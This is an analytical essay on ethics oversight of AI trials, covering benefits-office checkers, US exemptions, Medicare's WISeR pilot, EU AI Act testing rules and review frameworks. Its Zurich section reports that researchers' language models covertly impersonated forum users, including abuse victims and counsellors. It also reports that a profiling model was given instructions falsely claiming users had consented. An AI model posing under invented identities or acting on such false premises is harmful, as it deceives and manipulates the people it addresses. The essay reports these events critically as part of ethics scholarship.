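Premise 3 holds better in some organisations than in others. An intensive-care nurse has professional duties to the patient, and nobody on the ward gains from an infection, but a benefits agency saves money when it wrongly refuses a claim. Internal accountability did little for people with Robodebts, even though the department responsible had the pilot's results and the lawyers' warnings.

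Premise 4 is true, but the length of the delay depends on the kind of review. If Borror was right about Keystone, one board could have dealt with the study quickly and without asking every patient to sign a form. Separate reviews for each hospital would have taken far longer. The Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) later set January 2020 as the compliance date for new cooperative research provisions, which generally require American sites in the same federally funded study to rely on a single board.

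The usual reply to this argument is that risk, not purpose, should trigger review. Applicants care about how likely they are to lose their benefit because of the trial, how badly the loss would hurt and whether they could get the money back. On this view, Keystone needed almost no scrutiny even though it was research, while a pilot that accuses people of fraud needs a great deal, even if the agency running it has no interest in generalizable knowledge.

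That seems mostly right to me as a matter of ethics, but it runs into two practical problems.

The people who want a trial rarely know its risk in advance, so someone has to make a first estimate. A manager who has already bought the checker is a poor choice to make it.

Organisations also make risky changes all the time. A benefits office that cuts its staff or redesigns a form may cause more wrongful denials than any checker, and a board that had to approve every such change would have little time for anything else. A short screening by someone outside the project would remove much of this burden, provided that only changes with a real chance of making people lose their entitlements went to the board. Purpose would still matter, because a researcher who needs a clean comparison has a motive to leave some people without help.

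### When the study observes staff

Suppose the university redesigns its trial to study how carefully caseworkers read files when they know a checker will review some of those files afterwards. The caseworkers are clearly human subjects. The office removes the names and gives the researchers only totals, such as 55 wrong denials out of 500.

On a narrow reading of the rule, the applicants are no longer subjects, because the researchers never deal with them and hold nothing that identifies them. Yet 35 households in this study risk going without food money, which is more serious than the embarrassment a caseworker risks. The rule's criteria for approval concern risks to subjects, so a board that accepts the narrow reading has no clear duty to weigh the risk to the households.

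A similar case arose in the follow-up to Keystone. An HHS letter of July 2008 describes a study to test whether Michigan's results would hold in other states. Hospitals would send Johns Hopkins their totals for infections and catheter-days, which they already collected to monitor care, and staff would fill in safety-culture surveys that didn't identify them. Patients had the most to lose from an infection, but the study would include them only in the hospitals' totals.

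Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady note in *Institutional Review Board Approval* that AI trials in ordinary medical care sometimes use only de-identified data and so need no board review. Researchers can instead enroll patients and follow their outcomes, as they did in the Kenyan trial, even though they randomly assigned clinical officers rather than patients.

On a broader reading, applicants might count as research subjects, because intervening includes changing a person's surroundings, and a new way of handling someone's claim arguably does that. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, adopted the Common Rule's definition of intervention for its own policies in March 2026. SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026) predicts that this will bring more NIH-funded studies under the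 agency's registration and reporting requirements. The change doesn't settle whether applicants count, because a researcher must also obtain information about the individual, and a total across applicants may not meet that requirement.

A board should at least ask who could be harmed by a study, even if the rule doesn't count them as research subjects, because a caseworker's mistake can take away somebody's income. The narrow reading leaves out the people an employee serves for a sensible reason, since counting them would give a study of telephone training at a bank thousands of subjects.

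### The planned revision

The definitions of research and human subject did not change in 2025 or the first nine months of 2026, but HHS is working on a revision of the rule. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* mentions clearer terminology, more exemptions for certain low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a study. By July 2026 the plan had reached the proposed-rule stage of the federal agenda, according to the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities.

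The proposal would bring a "more risk-based application" of the protections, according to the agenda entry quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026). Gill, a strong critic of the administration, expects weaker safeguards for vulnerable people. HHS had not published the proposed text when she wrote in late September, so it is too early to say whether she is right.

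A risk-based rule sounds like what Keystone's defenders wanted, and more exemptions might well spare the next checklist project a year of argument. But exemptions only release research that the rule already covers. They would not extend the rule to a benefits office that tests a checker for its own use, or to a vendor that pays for its own trial. While preparing the 2017 revision, the government proposed to exclude some quality improvement from the rule and to extend the rule to certain clinical trials without federal funding, but it adopted neither proposal.

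## Rules for government pilots in the United States and Europe

All three benefits-office trials could probably avoid ethics board review. Only the university's seemed to need it, because it had a federal grant, but the Common Rule has an exemption for studies of public benefit programmes (45 CFR 46.104(d)(5)) that probably covers the trial.

### The exemption for public benefit programmes

The Social Security Administration's copy of the text, *Exempt research*, sets two main conditions. A federal agency must conduct, support or approve the project, and the project must aim to "study, evaluate, improve, or otherwise examine" a public benefit or service programme, including the procedures for obtaining benefits and possible changes to them. Adding a checker to food assistance claims is such a change. With federal support, researchers could divide the month's denials at random, and no board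 would have to consider what happens to the 35 households if caseworkers become less careful.

Some other exemptions apply only to low-risk research. The one for brief behavioural experiments, for instance, covers only those that are harmless, painless and unlikely to do significant lasting damage. The exemption for benefit programmes has no such limit, so a trial that puts a family's money for food at risk can still qualify.

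### Crane v. Mathews and the 1983 rule

In the 1970s Georgia obtained federal permission for a demonstration project that would charge a fee towards medical services to patients on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The law normally barred such fees, called copayments. Medicaid recipients sued, and in Crane v. Mathews (1976) a federal court agreed that the health department's own research rules required an ethics board to review the project first. The court halted the copayments until a board had done so.

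The department first proposed an exemption for large studies of social programmes in 1979, but its final rules of January 1981 left it out and called board review of such research "appropriate". But in March 1982 the department waived the research rules for Medicaid copayment projects, the kind at issue in Crane, and proposed a general exemption. Its regulations still included a note about the waiver almost 40 years later (HHS, 2021).

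HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1982) gave three reasons for exempting these projects from board review. Senior officials already reviewed them at length, so a board would only add cost and delay. When Congress created the programmes, it presumably expected agencies to evaluate them without a board being able to veto the evaluations. Board procedures, particularly those for consent, also did not suit such projects.

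The department received about 50 comments. Several states welcomed the plan, but most comments came from groups that represented benefit recipients, and most of those opposed it. Some comments cited Crane. In the final notice, HHS's *Exemption of Certain Research and Demonstration Projects From Regulations* (1983), the department replied that the court had only interpreted the rules as they stood at the time and had never found that the copayments put anyone at risk. The reply was fair within limits, since Crane established that the department had to follow its own rules, which it was now changing.

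### Can officials review their own projects?

The most serious objection came from the President's Commission, which Congress had set up to advise on the ethics of medicine and research. It argued that official review duplicates a board's review only if the reviewers include people independent of the programme, some from outside government, and people who know research ethics. It accepted that asking everyone for consent could wreck a social experiment, but it wanted a board, not the officials running the programme, to decide when researchers could do without consent.

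The commission worried most about projects that cut benefits for some people while others in the same position kept theirs. As a compromise, it suggested applying the exemption unless a project limited or reduced benefits that people would otherwise receive.

HHS rejected the compromise. It said that officials regularly decide who may receive benefits and at what level, while board members are experts in medical and behavioural research. It also said that many of the projects, "if not most", could be seen as reducing benefits in some way, so the compromise would remove most of the exemption.

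The point about expertise is sound, since a committee of doctors and psychologists may not know how long a family can wait for a food payment, or that a change in one benefit can reduce another. Putting benefits lawyers and former claimants on the board would address this. The commission's complaint about independence would remain. HHS trusted officials because they were "responsible for [the programmes'] successful operation", but that responsibility gives them a motive to overlook bad news. Robodebt's managers had the same motive, even though they knew their programme extremely well.

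HHS's reply about benefit cuts also weakens its case. If most of these projects could leave somebody with less money, then most carried the risk that worried the commission. The number of such projects is a practical reason not to send each one to a full board, but a quicker review for the less harmful ones would have solved that problem.

The commission's compromise also has a weakness, at least for safety interventions. It depended on a project's effect on benefit levels, which the checker is not supposed to change. The 35 households lose money through mistakes nobody planned. An office could honestly describe the trial as an effort to reduce wrongful denials, and the trial might well have stayed exempt under the compromise.

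HHS made one concession, which barred the government from funding an exempt project without a participant's written consent if the health secretary decided that the project endangered that person's physical, mental or emotional well-being. The rule was strict but applied only if the department found its own project dangerous. The current exemption omits the clause, although a separate federal statute still places a similar condition on HHS spending.

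### What remains of the safeguards

The current text adds a requirement that agencies put each exempt project on a public list before the research involves anyone. In 2022, HHS told researchers that they could not begin any part of a study involving people until the project was listed. ASPE's *IRB Exemption* is one such list, kept by the HHS office for planning and evaluation. Its entries give a title, a summary, the contractor and the dates. Journalists and advocacy groups can use the list to find out that a study exists, but entries do not have to state the study's risks or give a contact. A person whose claim is in the study is unlikely to come across the list.

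Under older HHS guidance, a university may decline to use the exemption and send the study to its review board anyway, and federal staff should not discourage it from doing so. The exemption was also narrower under that guidance than its present wording suggests, because a specific federal law had to authorise the project and significant intrusions on privacy were excluded.

The exemption doesn't cover purely state or city projects. These still seldom need review, because the Common Rule usually doesn't apply to them. The gap could matter in Maryland, where state law is broader. A city there that studied a checker in its own rent assistance program would probably need board review, while a federally supported study of the same checker in food assistance would not. States can also relax their own rules for AI pilots, as Utah did for an AI prescriber.

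### The White House conditions for AI pilots

Federal agencies must follow a second set of rules when a pilot uses AI. These are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees the agencies for the president. The memorandum concerns "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if agencies rely on it to decide claims for critical federal benefits, detect benefit fraud or allocate care in public insurance.

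Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment, and someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must be able to get a human review and appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document these minimum practices, and they must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply.

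Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices on four conditions:

- The pilot is limited in scale and duration.
- The agency's chief AI officer certifies that it may go ahead, and the agency keeps a central record of the certification.
- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency still applies the minimum practices where practicable.

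The exemption is partly sensible. An agency can't describe how a system performs in real use until it has tried the system somewhere, and a two-week test in one office does not need the same paperwork as a national launch. But the exemption also covers independent review and appeals, which take little work when few people are involved and matter more when the system is new.

The conditions are also loose. The memorandum doesn't limit how many people a pilot can involve or how long it can last. The chief AI officer who certifies the pilot is also appointed to "champion" the agency's AI goals. The choice to opt out belongs to individuals "who may interact with the AI". At the benefits office, that arguably means the caseworker, since the applicant only fills in a form that the checker later reads.

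Skipping a safeguard takes more work outside a pilot than within one, which gives officials in a hurry a reason to call a project a pilot. Outside a pilot, the agency's chief AI officer must assess the risks of that particular system in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The memorandum requires no such summary when the officer certifies a pilot, although agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

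In March 2026, when M-25-21 was still the governing policy, *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compared it with the Biden administration memorandum it had replaced and identified the pilot exemption as new. The earlier policy also required opt-outs for AI that affected people's rights, while M-25-21 relies more on appeals after the decision. Langevin expects agencies to use their wider discretion unevenly, because some have specialist AI staff and others have an official who handles AI alongside unrelated duties.

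The memorandum covers AI that federal agencies use, or that others use on their behalf, and it creates no rights for the public, so none of this would help an applicant at a state benefits office.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

WISeR, a very large pilot run under these rules, is Medicare's six-year trial of prior authorisation in six states. It covers 41 types of service, including steroid injections for back pain. Under CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025), a doctor can ask the reviewing company for approval before treating the patient. If the doctor treats the patient without asking, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Software alone may approve a request but not refuse one.

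After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as many times as necessary and ask to discuss it with another clinician. A formal appeal is available only after Medicare has denied a claim, so someone must first perform the procedure without knowing who will pay for it.

WISeR is an experiment in the ordinary sense. CMS picked the six states so that it could compare each with other states in the same claims-processing region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025). Patients and doctors in the six states cannot opt out, and the Research Service warned before the launch that people included without their consent might sue.

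WISeR's legal basis is section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which lets the health secretary test new ways of paying for care that reduce spending while preserving or improving its quality. The secretary can waive other laws for these tests, and CMS waived provisions that might have limited prior authorisation or restricted who could carry it out. The Common Rule's exemption explicitly mentions section 1115A waivers, so WISeR fits its wording almost exactly. Review by the responsible officials was enough, as HHS had wanted in 1983.

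Those officials did consider harm to patients. They tried to exclude services for which a delay would be dangerous, and they could cite an evaluation of an earlier prior authorisation programme for scheduled ambulance rides, which had found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. They also had some reason to expect quick decisions. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), the notice that launched the pilot, reported that some private Medicare plans approved clear-cut requests almost instantly.

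The actual start was much worse. Hanson describes a February letter in which CMS told the Arizona contractor it had learned that "no prior authorization determination letters had been sent" to doctors or patients. The company blamed a compressed timetable and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. Ohio's contractor missed its January deadline for opening an online portal, got a month's extension and missed that too. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to take about two weeks from start to finish.

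Doctors and patients called the trial "horrendous" in Tahir (2026), *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for government records and released about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026), writing for the group in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. Complaints and a hospital association's survey can't establish how common the harm is, and both come from people with reasons to dislike the programme. Patients can't do much to challenge a decision they never receive, and the missing letters are firmer evidence because CMS itself raised the problem.

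The first independent results appeared in November. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises a study that used health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected from trends elsewhere. Use of the other services fell by nearly 20%. Both declines were largest in the first three months and then shrank.

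CMS wanted use of these services to fall, but the number doesn't distinguish unnecessary injections that Medicare avoided from useful ones that patients went without. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, calls this the key question that the researchers can't yet answer. The decline was also greatest when the contractors' systems were working worst, so some of it may reflect missing letters and a portal that didn't open rather than patients' need for treatment.

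The pilot is also poorly designed to show how many wrongful refusals are prevented by its main safety intervention, the clinician who reviews each refusal. All the companies have to use one, so comparing Ohio with a state outside the pilot measures only the effect of the whole programme. CMS will learn something from the refusals that doctors get reversed, but not about patients whose doctors gave up.

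WISeR would have difficulty qualifying as a pilot under M-25-21, because six years in six states is hard to describe as limited and nobody can opt out. If AI is a principal basis for the companies' decisions, the full minimum practices should apply unless the chief AI officer waives some of them. CMS could answer that the software only approves requests and clinicians make the refusals. The strength of that answer depends on how closely clinicians review the requests the software did not approve.

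In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that HHS should have submitted the notice launching WISeR to Congress before it took effect (*Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). HHS had argued that the notice was only guidance, but GAO found that it substantially affected the rights and obligations of doctors and patients. In July the Senate voted 46 to 50, along party lines, against taking up a resolution to repeal the programme. In June a House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but Congress instead passed a stopgap spending law, which left WISeR running and expires on 11 December.

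An ethics board might not have spotted a contractor's bad software, but it could have insisted that no state start until its contractor could send out decision letters. That was the most useful condition, and it required no technical knowledge. CMS could have set it too, but a reviewer with no stake in the January launch date would have found it easier to insist. The Senate voted six months after the launch, and could only take up or reject a repeal of the whole programme.

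### Testing under the EU AI Act

The European Union is more cautious about tests on real people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, generally does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, but under Article 2(8) it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Articles 60 and 61 set conditions for testing high-risk systems this way outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised testing schemes. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or healthcare, and those that employers use to select job applicants.

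The Act's conditions, in the 2024 text, are far stricter than those WISeR had to meet:

| | EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | WISeR |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A national market surveillance authority approves the testing plan | CMS approves its own pilot |
| Time limit | Six months, with a possible extension of six more | Six years |
| Consent | Each participant gives informed consent beforehand and can withdraw without penalty | Patients cannot opt out |
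| Reversal | It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output | Doctors can resubmit refused requests, and appeals are available after a denied claim |

The organiser must also register the test, report serious incidents, and suspend or end the test if it can't reduce the danger. In law enforcement, the organiser can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not harm the people involved.

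Approval by a market surveillance authority is a limited safeguard. The authority checks whether products follow the law and need not include anyone who knows research ethics, although the Act leaves in place any ethical review that other laws require. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the organiser can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. Otherwise, a busy regulator could let a risky trial through without reading the plan.

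The comparison with WISeR also makes the EU rules look somewhat more protective than they are, because Articles 60 and 61 apply to testing before release. Once a system has met the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, an authority can use it on the whole population without asking anyone for consent under these articles. A European health insurer could launch something like WISeR as an ordinary service. A small test may therefore face stricter requirements than full use, as in the United States.

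The 2024 text of the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the testing rules and most of the high-risk requirements. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the requirements for systems in areas such as benefits and hiring to December 2027. Under that timetable, an office could put such a system straight into service before then without meeting the requirements, so it would have little reason to ask permission for a six-month test. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

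The benefits office's checker might not even count as high-risk. The Act makes an exception for systems that only improve the result of a completed human activity, or that look for departures from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement. A vendor could argue that the checker qualifies because it examines denials that a caseworker has already reviewed. However, the exception does not cover systems that profile people, and a checker that assesses a household's finances may well do so. If the vendor won the argument, Article 60 would cover the system that recommends denials but not the checker added as a safeguard.

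If the vendor lost, the office would need consent from all 500 applicants in the checked group, including those whose files the checker never flags, because they are the ones at risk from a less careful caseworker. The reversal condition would protect them less well than applicants whose files are flagged. A reviewer can easily disregard a mistaken flag, but the 35 new wrongful denials come from caseworkers who reviewed unflagged files less carefully, so there is no checker output to reverse. To find those households during the trial, the office would have to recheck a sample of the unflagged denials by hand.

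## How ethics boards review studies of AI systems

A university can decline the exemption for public benefit programmes and send the benefits-office trial to its review board anyway. The board would then judge the trial by section 46.111 of the Common Rule, whose current text is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. To approve a study, a board must find that:

- the researchers have kept the risks to subjects as low as a sound design allows;
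- the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge;
- the choice of subjects is fair;
- the researchers will ask for informed consent, unless the board can waive it;
- they will keep a record of that consent, or have permission not to;
- where appropriate, they will monitor the data to keep subjects safe;
- where appropriate, they will protect subjects' privacy.

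Researchers must also add safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure. Under the rule, this group includes economically disadvantaged people, so the safeguards would cover most applicants for food assistance if the board treats the applicants as research subjects.

Under the first criterion, the board can ask whether the researchers could learn some of what they want without using live claims. The researchers could run the checker on closed files to see how many wrong denials it catches. They need a live trial only to study the caseworkers' reaction, so the board could insist on seeing the results from closed files first.

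The second criterion is much harder to apply. If the caseworkers become less careful, the second reviewer reverses 30 wrong denials in the checked group of 500, but the caseworkers let through 35 new ones. The rule doesn't set how much knowledge would justify five extra wrong denials, or whether one household's gain makes up for another's loss, so two careful boards could easily disagree about which trial is better. A larger trial wouldn't help, because about 1,000 households would newly lose their benefit in a trial big enough to detect so small a difference.

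### Harm that comes after the study

Under the rule, a board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, as research risks. This is sensible because otherwise board members who disliked food assistance could refuse a study because its results might make the programme more popular.

An AI system often does most of its harm after the study, when an organisation puts it into general use. If a university had built Rotterdam's fraud-risk model as a research project, the university's ethics board would have considered the privacy of the people whose past investigations supplied the training data. Effects on the roughly 30,000 people whom the city went on to score would probably have counted as long-range effects.

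The instruction also makes the comparison lopsided, because a board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour but may not count the harm people do by applying it. If the caseworkers become less careful but the benefits-office trial is too small to show it, the director might well switch the checker on for every case. At 70 a month, 840 households would newly lose their benefit in the first year, but the board can weigh only the 35 households in the trial.

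A board can address this without breaking the rule by asking which result would persuade the office to drop the checker, and whether the trial is large enough to produce it. If the office intends to keep the checker whatever the result, the knowledge is less important, and the board has less reason to accept a risk to anybody.

### The three-stage framework

The federal criteria apply equally to a survey, a drug trial and a study of an AI system. In *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose applying them to AI through review that becomes stricter as the system gets closer to affecting people. They developed this approach from medical device guidance, then extended it to education and social research.

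Before development begins, the researchers write down what the system is for, whom it is for, where it will operate and which decisions its outputs may influence. In one of the paper's examples, a score predicts which students will struggle. Advisers may use the score to offer help, but nobody may use it for discipline or enrolment, or put it in a student's official record. For the benefits office, the statement could limit the checker to sending denials to a second reviewer. If a manager later wanted to use the flags to look for fraud, the board would have a document showing that this was a different project.

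In the first stage, the researchers train the system on existing data, and nobody acts on what it produces. The board checks whether privacy is protected and whether the data represent the people the system will eventually serve. The researchers must not claim yet that the system is useful, because a model that finds patterns in old cancer scans, for example, has not helped a doctor diagnose anyone.

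In the second stage, people rate or compare the system's outputs, but the outputs can't influence a real decision. For example, advisers might judge risk scores for past or invented students. The board looks at accuracy, differences between demographic groups, and how the system handles ambiguous inputs. The approval letter should specify the controls that keep outputs away from decisions and official records.

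The third stage is real-world use. Before a medical system gets this far, boards already formally ask whether the software counts as a medical device. Eto and colleagues suggest an equivalent for other fields, called a decision-influence determination. The board asks whether the system meaningfully influences decisions that affect people's rights, opportunities, treatment, evaluation or access to services. If it does, the study belongs in the third stage, even if the researchers call it a validation exercise.

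This is a better question than whether the organisers want generalizable knowledge, because it concerns what happens to the applicant. But a board that examined only the checker's outputs would miss the danger of caseworkers becoming less careful, so it should also ask how staff will behave once they know about the system.

Studies in the third stage need four safeguards. Professionals and the people affected must be able to contest or override the system's outputs without penalty. Participants should know when AI is involved in a decision about them, and if the study requires deception, the researchers must explain it afterwards. A monitoring plan must state what the researchers will measure, how often, who will act on the results, and what would lead the researchers to change or stop the study. A decommissioning plan must describe how they will switch the system off when the study ends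 or has to stop early.

The last of these sounds like an administrative detail, but in the benefits office it could matter more than the right to override. The office can switch the checker off in an afternoon, while caseworkers who have got used to it may need weeks to become careful again. During those weeks, applicants would have neither safeguard. The office would lose the checker's 60 corrections a month and keep the 70 extra errors, so wrong denials would run at

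100 + 70 = 170

a month, far worse than either the old procedure or the new one. A good decommissioning plan would therefore keep the second reviewer at work for a while after the checker has gone.

The framework offers less protection against harm that occurs after the study. Eto and colleagues want boards to consider systems that get worse over time, institutions that use them for new purposes, and people who avoid a service because they feel watched. A board can weigh these effects on the study's participants, but once an institution adopts the system for ordinary service, the board's responsibility ends and the institution's other governance bodies take over. A hospital may have such a body, but in a county benefits office the only oversight may come from the manager who bought the checker.

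### Evidence for the framework and its rivals

Between October 2024 and November 2025, Eto and colleagues presented the framework at more than 28 universities, medical centres and conferences. They asked audiences to think aloud as they worked through invented case studies, and revised the framework until few new suggestions came in. By their count, at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, including the University of Washington. Reviewers said they felt more confident.

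This is decent evidence that boards wanted help with AI and found the framework usable, but very weak evidence that participants are safer. Confident reviewers can still approve a dangerous study, and people who thank a speaker are not a neutral sample. Eto and colleagues acknowledge that many AI ethics frameworks have had little measurable effect on health outcomes, and their own figures don't show that theirs is different.

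The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, piloted a set of extra AI questions for its ethics boards. The pilot reported how easy reviewers found it to assess studies. Eto and colleagues, who propose a competing framework, rightly object that this doesn't show that the questions changed any decision or protected anyone. They add that the questions ask researchers to describe a system's transparency, for example, without telling the board what a good answer looks like. Their framework gives more guidance on this, but reviewers' confidence is no better a measure of safety than how easy they find the review.

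A more useful test would be to send the same study plans, some with a serious hidden flaw, to boards that use the framework and boards that don't. The organisers could then count how often each group found the flaws and how often boards in the same group agreed. This still wouldn't measure harm to participants, but it would be much cheaper and wouldn't put anyone at risk.

Eto and colleagues describe two other models as having different aims. McCradden and colleagues set out a pathway for machine learning in medicine that goes from exploring data, through silent evaluation, to a prospective clinical study. These steps closely resemble the three stages, but a hospital could use both, because the pathway mainly guides researchers planning their work, whereas Eto and colleagues write for the board that has to judge a finished plan.

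Stanford's Ethics and Society Review addresses the gap in the federal rule. It considers risks to society, so it can ask about the 840 households that a review board has to ignore. It does this before the university funds a project, when researchers can still easily change it. But nobody knows at that stage how the caseworkers will react, so the reviewers would have to guess at the most important risk. Eto and colleagues also doubt that institutions with less money could manage the repeated rounds of discussion. A funder could reduce both problems by asking briefly about risks to society at the start and again before it pays for wider use.

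### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

None of these review models helps much if researchers can ignore the board. The University of Zurich learned this from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used language models to write arguments and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users, without telling forum members, moderators or Reddit. For some posts, another model first guessed the person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported that the researchers' instructions to that model falsely said users had given informed consent.

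The models posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was not harmful, so they evidently did not regard an invented identity as a harm. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 42.9% claimed a personal, professional or social identity to sound credible.

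The faculty's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 as one of four studies, and the only one that used AI bots, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and fully comply with the platform's rules. The forum banned AI-generated comments, and the researchers later admitted breaking this rule. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that telling people would have made the study impossible.

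Under its rules of procedure, the *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), a University of Zurich ethics committee can give a study a favourable opinion, a favourable opinion with conditions, or an unfavourable one. The rules give it no power to inspect a study, stop it or punish anyone, and the university described its assessments as recommendations that are not legally binding. An American board has much more authority over research covered by the Common Rule. University officials can't approve a study that the board has not approved, and the board can suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects unexpectedly come to serious harm.

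A board's binding powers only help if it knows what the researchers are doing. Search Engine Journal reported that the moderators accused the team of replacing the values-based arguments the committee had reviewed with personalised ones, without consulting it again. Under the committee's rules, researchers should apply again if a change raises a new problem on its ethics checklist, but they decide for themselves whether it does. A later University of Zurich guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), still leaves that decision to them when they have registered several studies together. This is a serious weakness for studies of AI systems, since rewriting a paragraph of instructions can completely change a system's behaviour.

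It is also unclear who was responsible. The university says the researchers are responsible because the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the experiment. Yet the faculty's ethics commission told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), which is hard to reconcile with the university's position. A board can avoid some of this confusion by suspending its approval when the lead researcher moves, until another institution takes over.

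The university at first defended the study, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal, that the project had produced important insights, and that blocking publication would be disproportionate and outside its remit. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would consult online communities before future experiments.

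### What a better review could have caught

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst described what she would have asked about the study. She would have asked whether the risks were no greater than those of daily life, whether the researchers could answer their question another way, whether the knowledge justified doing the study without consent, and whether they would tell people afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher needs a head teacher's permission to run a study in a school.

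The second question is harder to answer than the critics suggest. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on anyone. That method is much safer, but it can't establish whether someone who posted an opinion would change it. The Zurich researchers reported that their AI was three to six times as persuasive as humans, a striking result if correct. However, *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, noted that the study did not control for other bots or deleted posts. A weak design is also an ethical problem, because it reduces the knowledge that is supposed to justify the risk.

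Hurst admitted that she might not have foreseen an AI pretending to be a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. Such impersonation would probably have meant that the study was no longer low-risk. Even without foreseeing it, a committee could have discovered the impersonation by asking for ten sample comments. If the samples had resembled the comments that the researchers later posted, about four would have claimed an identity, and the chance that none did would have been well under 1%. The committee would have needed a new sample after the researchers switched to personalised arguments, but reading ten comments takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

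The forum's members risked distress and deception, but not their income, and the forum risked losing their trust. An advisory committee is an even poorer safeguard for a trial that could cut off someone's money for food, because the organisers may ignore its advice if they think the result is important enough.

### Review outside universities

Many tests of technology never involve a university. *Prototype Ethics* (Mollen, 2025), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines trials such as those of self-driving cars on public roads and predictive policing in nightlife districts. Mollen argues that such research needs ethical guidelines and independent oversight, whoever runs it, but that reviewers can't simply copy the rules for laboratory studies. Organisers often can't identify everyone who walks down a street, let alone ask them for consent.

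Mollen also argues that these trials "couple" people's options, so that someone can't choose an ordinary activity without also taking part in the research. This describes the benefits office well. The office knows who its applicants are and could easily write to them, but a family that needs food assistance can't go to another office without a checker. A right to withdraw would mean little to that family, because they would have to give up the benefit to use it.

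The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions for experiments with new technology that depend less on individual choice. They include getting approval from a democratically legitimate body, increasing the scale deliberately and gradually, and reversing harm or compensating for it. Democratic approval can't replace the other conditions. For example, the Australian Cabinet was democratically legitimate when it considered Robodebt, but officials had not told it how the scheme would calculate debts.

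Review boards unaffiliated with universities already exist, and a vendor could hire one to examine its trial. But a board that the vendor chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, and a vendor that dislikes the decision can try another board. A public board that covered benefits agencies and their suppliers would be more independent, and over time it would learn which kinds of trial go wrong.

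The usual objection is that boards are slow and don't understand the technology, and both complaints have some merit. Zurich's committee meets about every two months, and its rules allow it up to two months to give an opinion. If the checker works and caseworkers stay alert, each month of delay leaves 60 wrong denials in place that the office could have corrected, so a two-month wait leaves 120 households without their benefit. If the caseworkers relax, the same wait prevents a net 20 wrong denials. The office needs a trial because nobody knows beforehand which case applies, and it should keep the wait short for the same reason.

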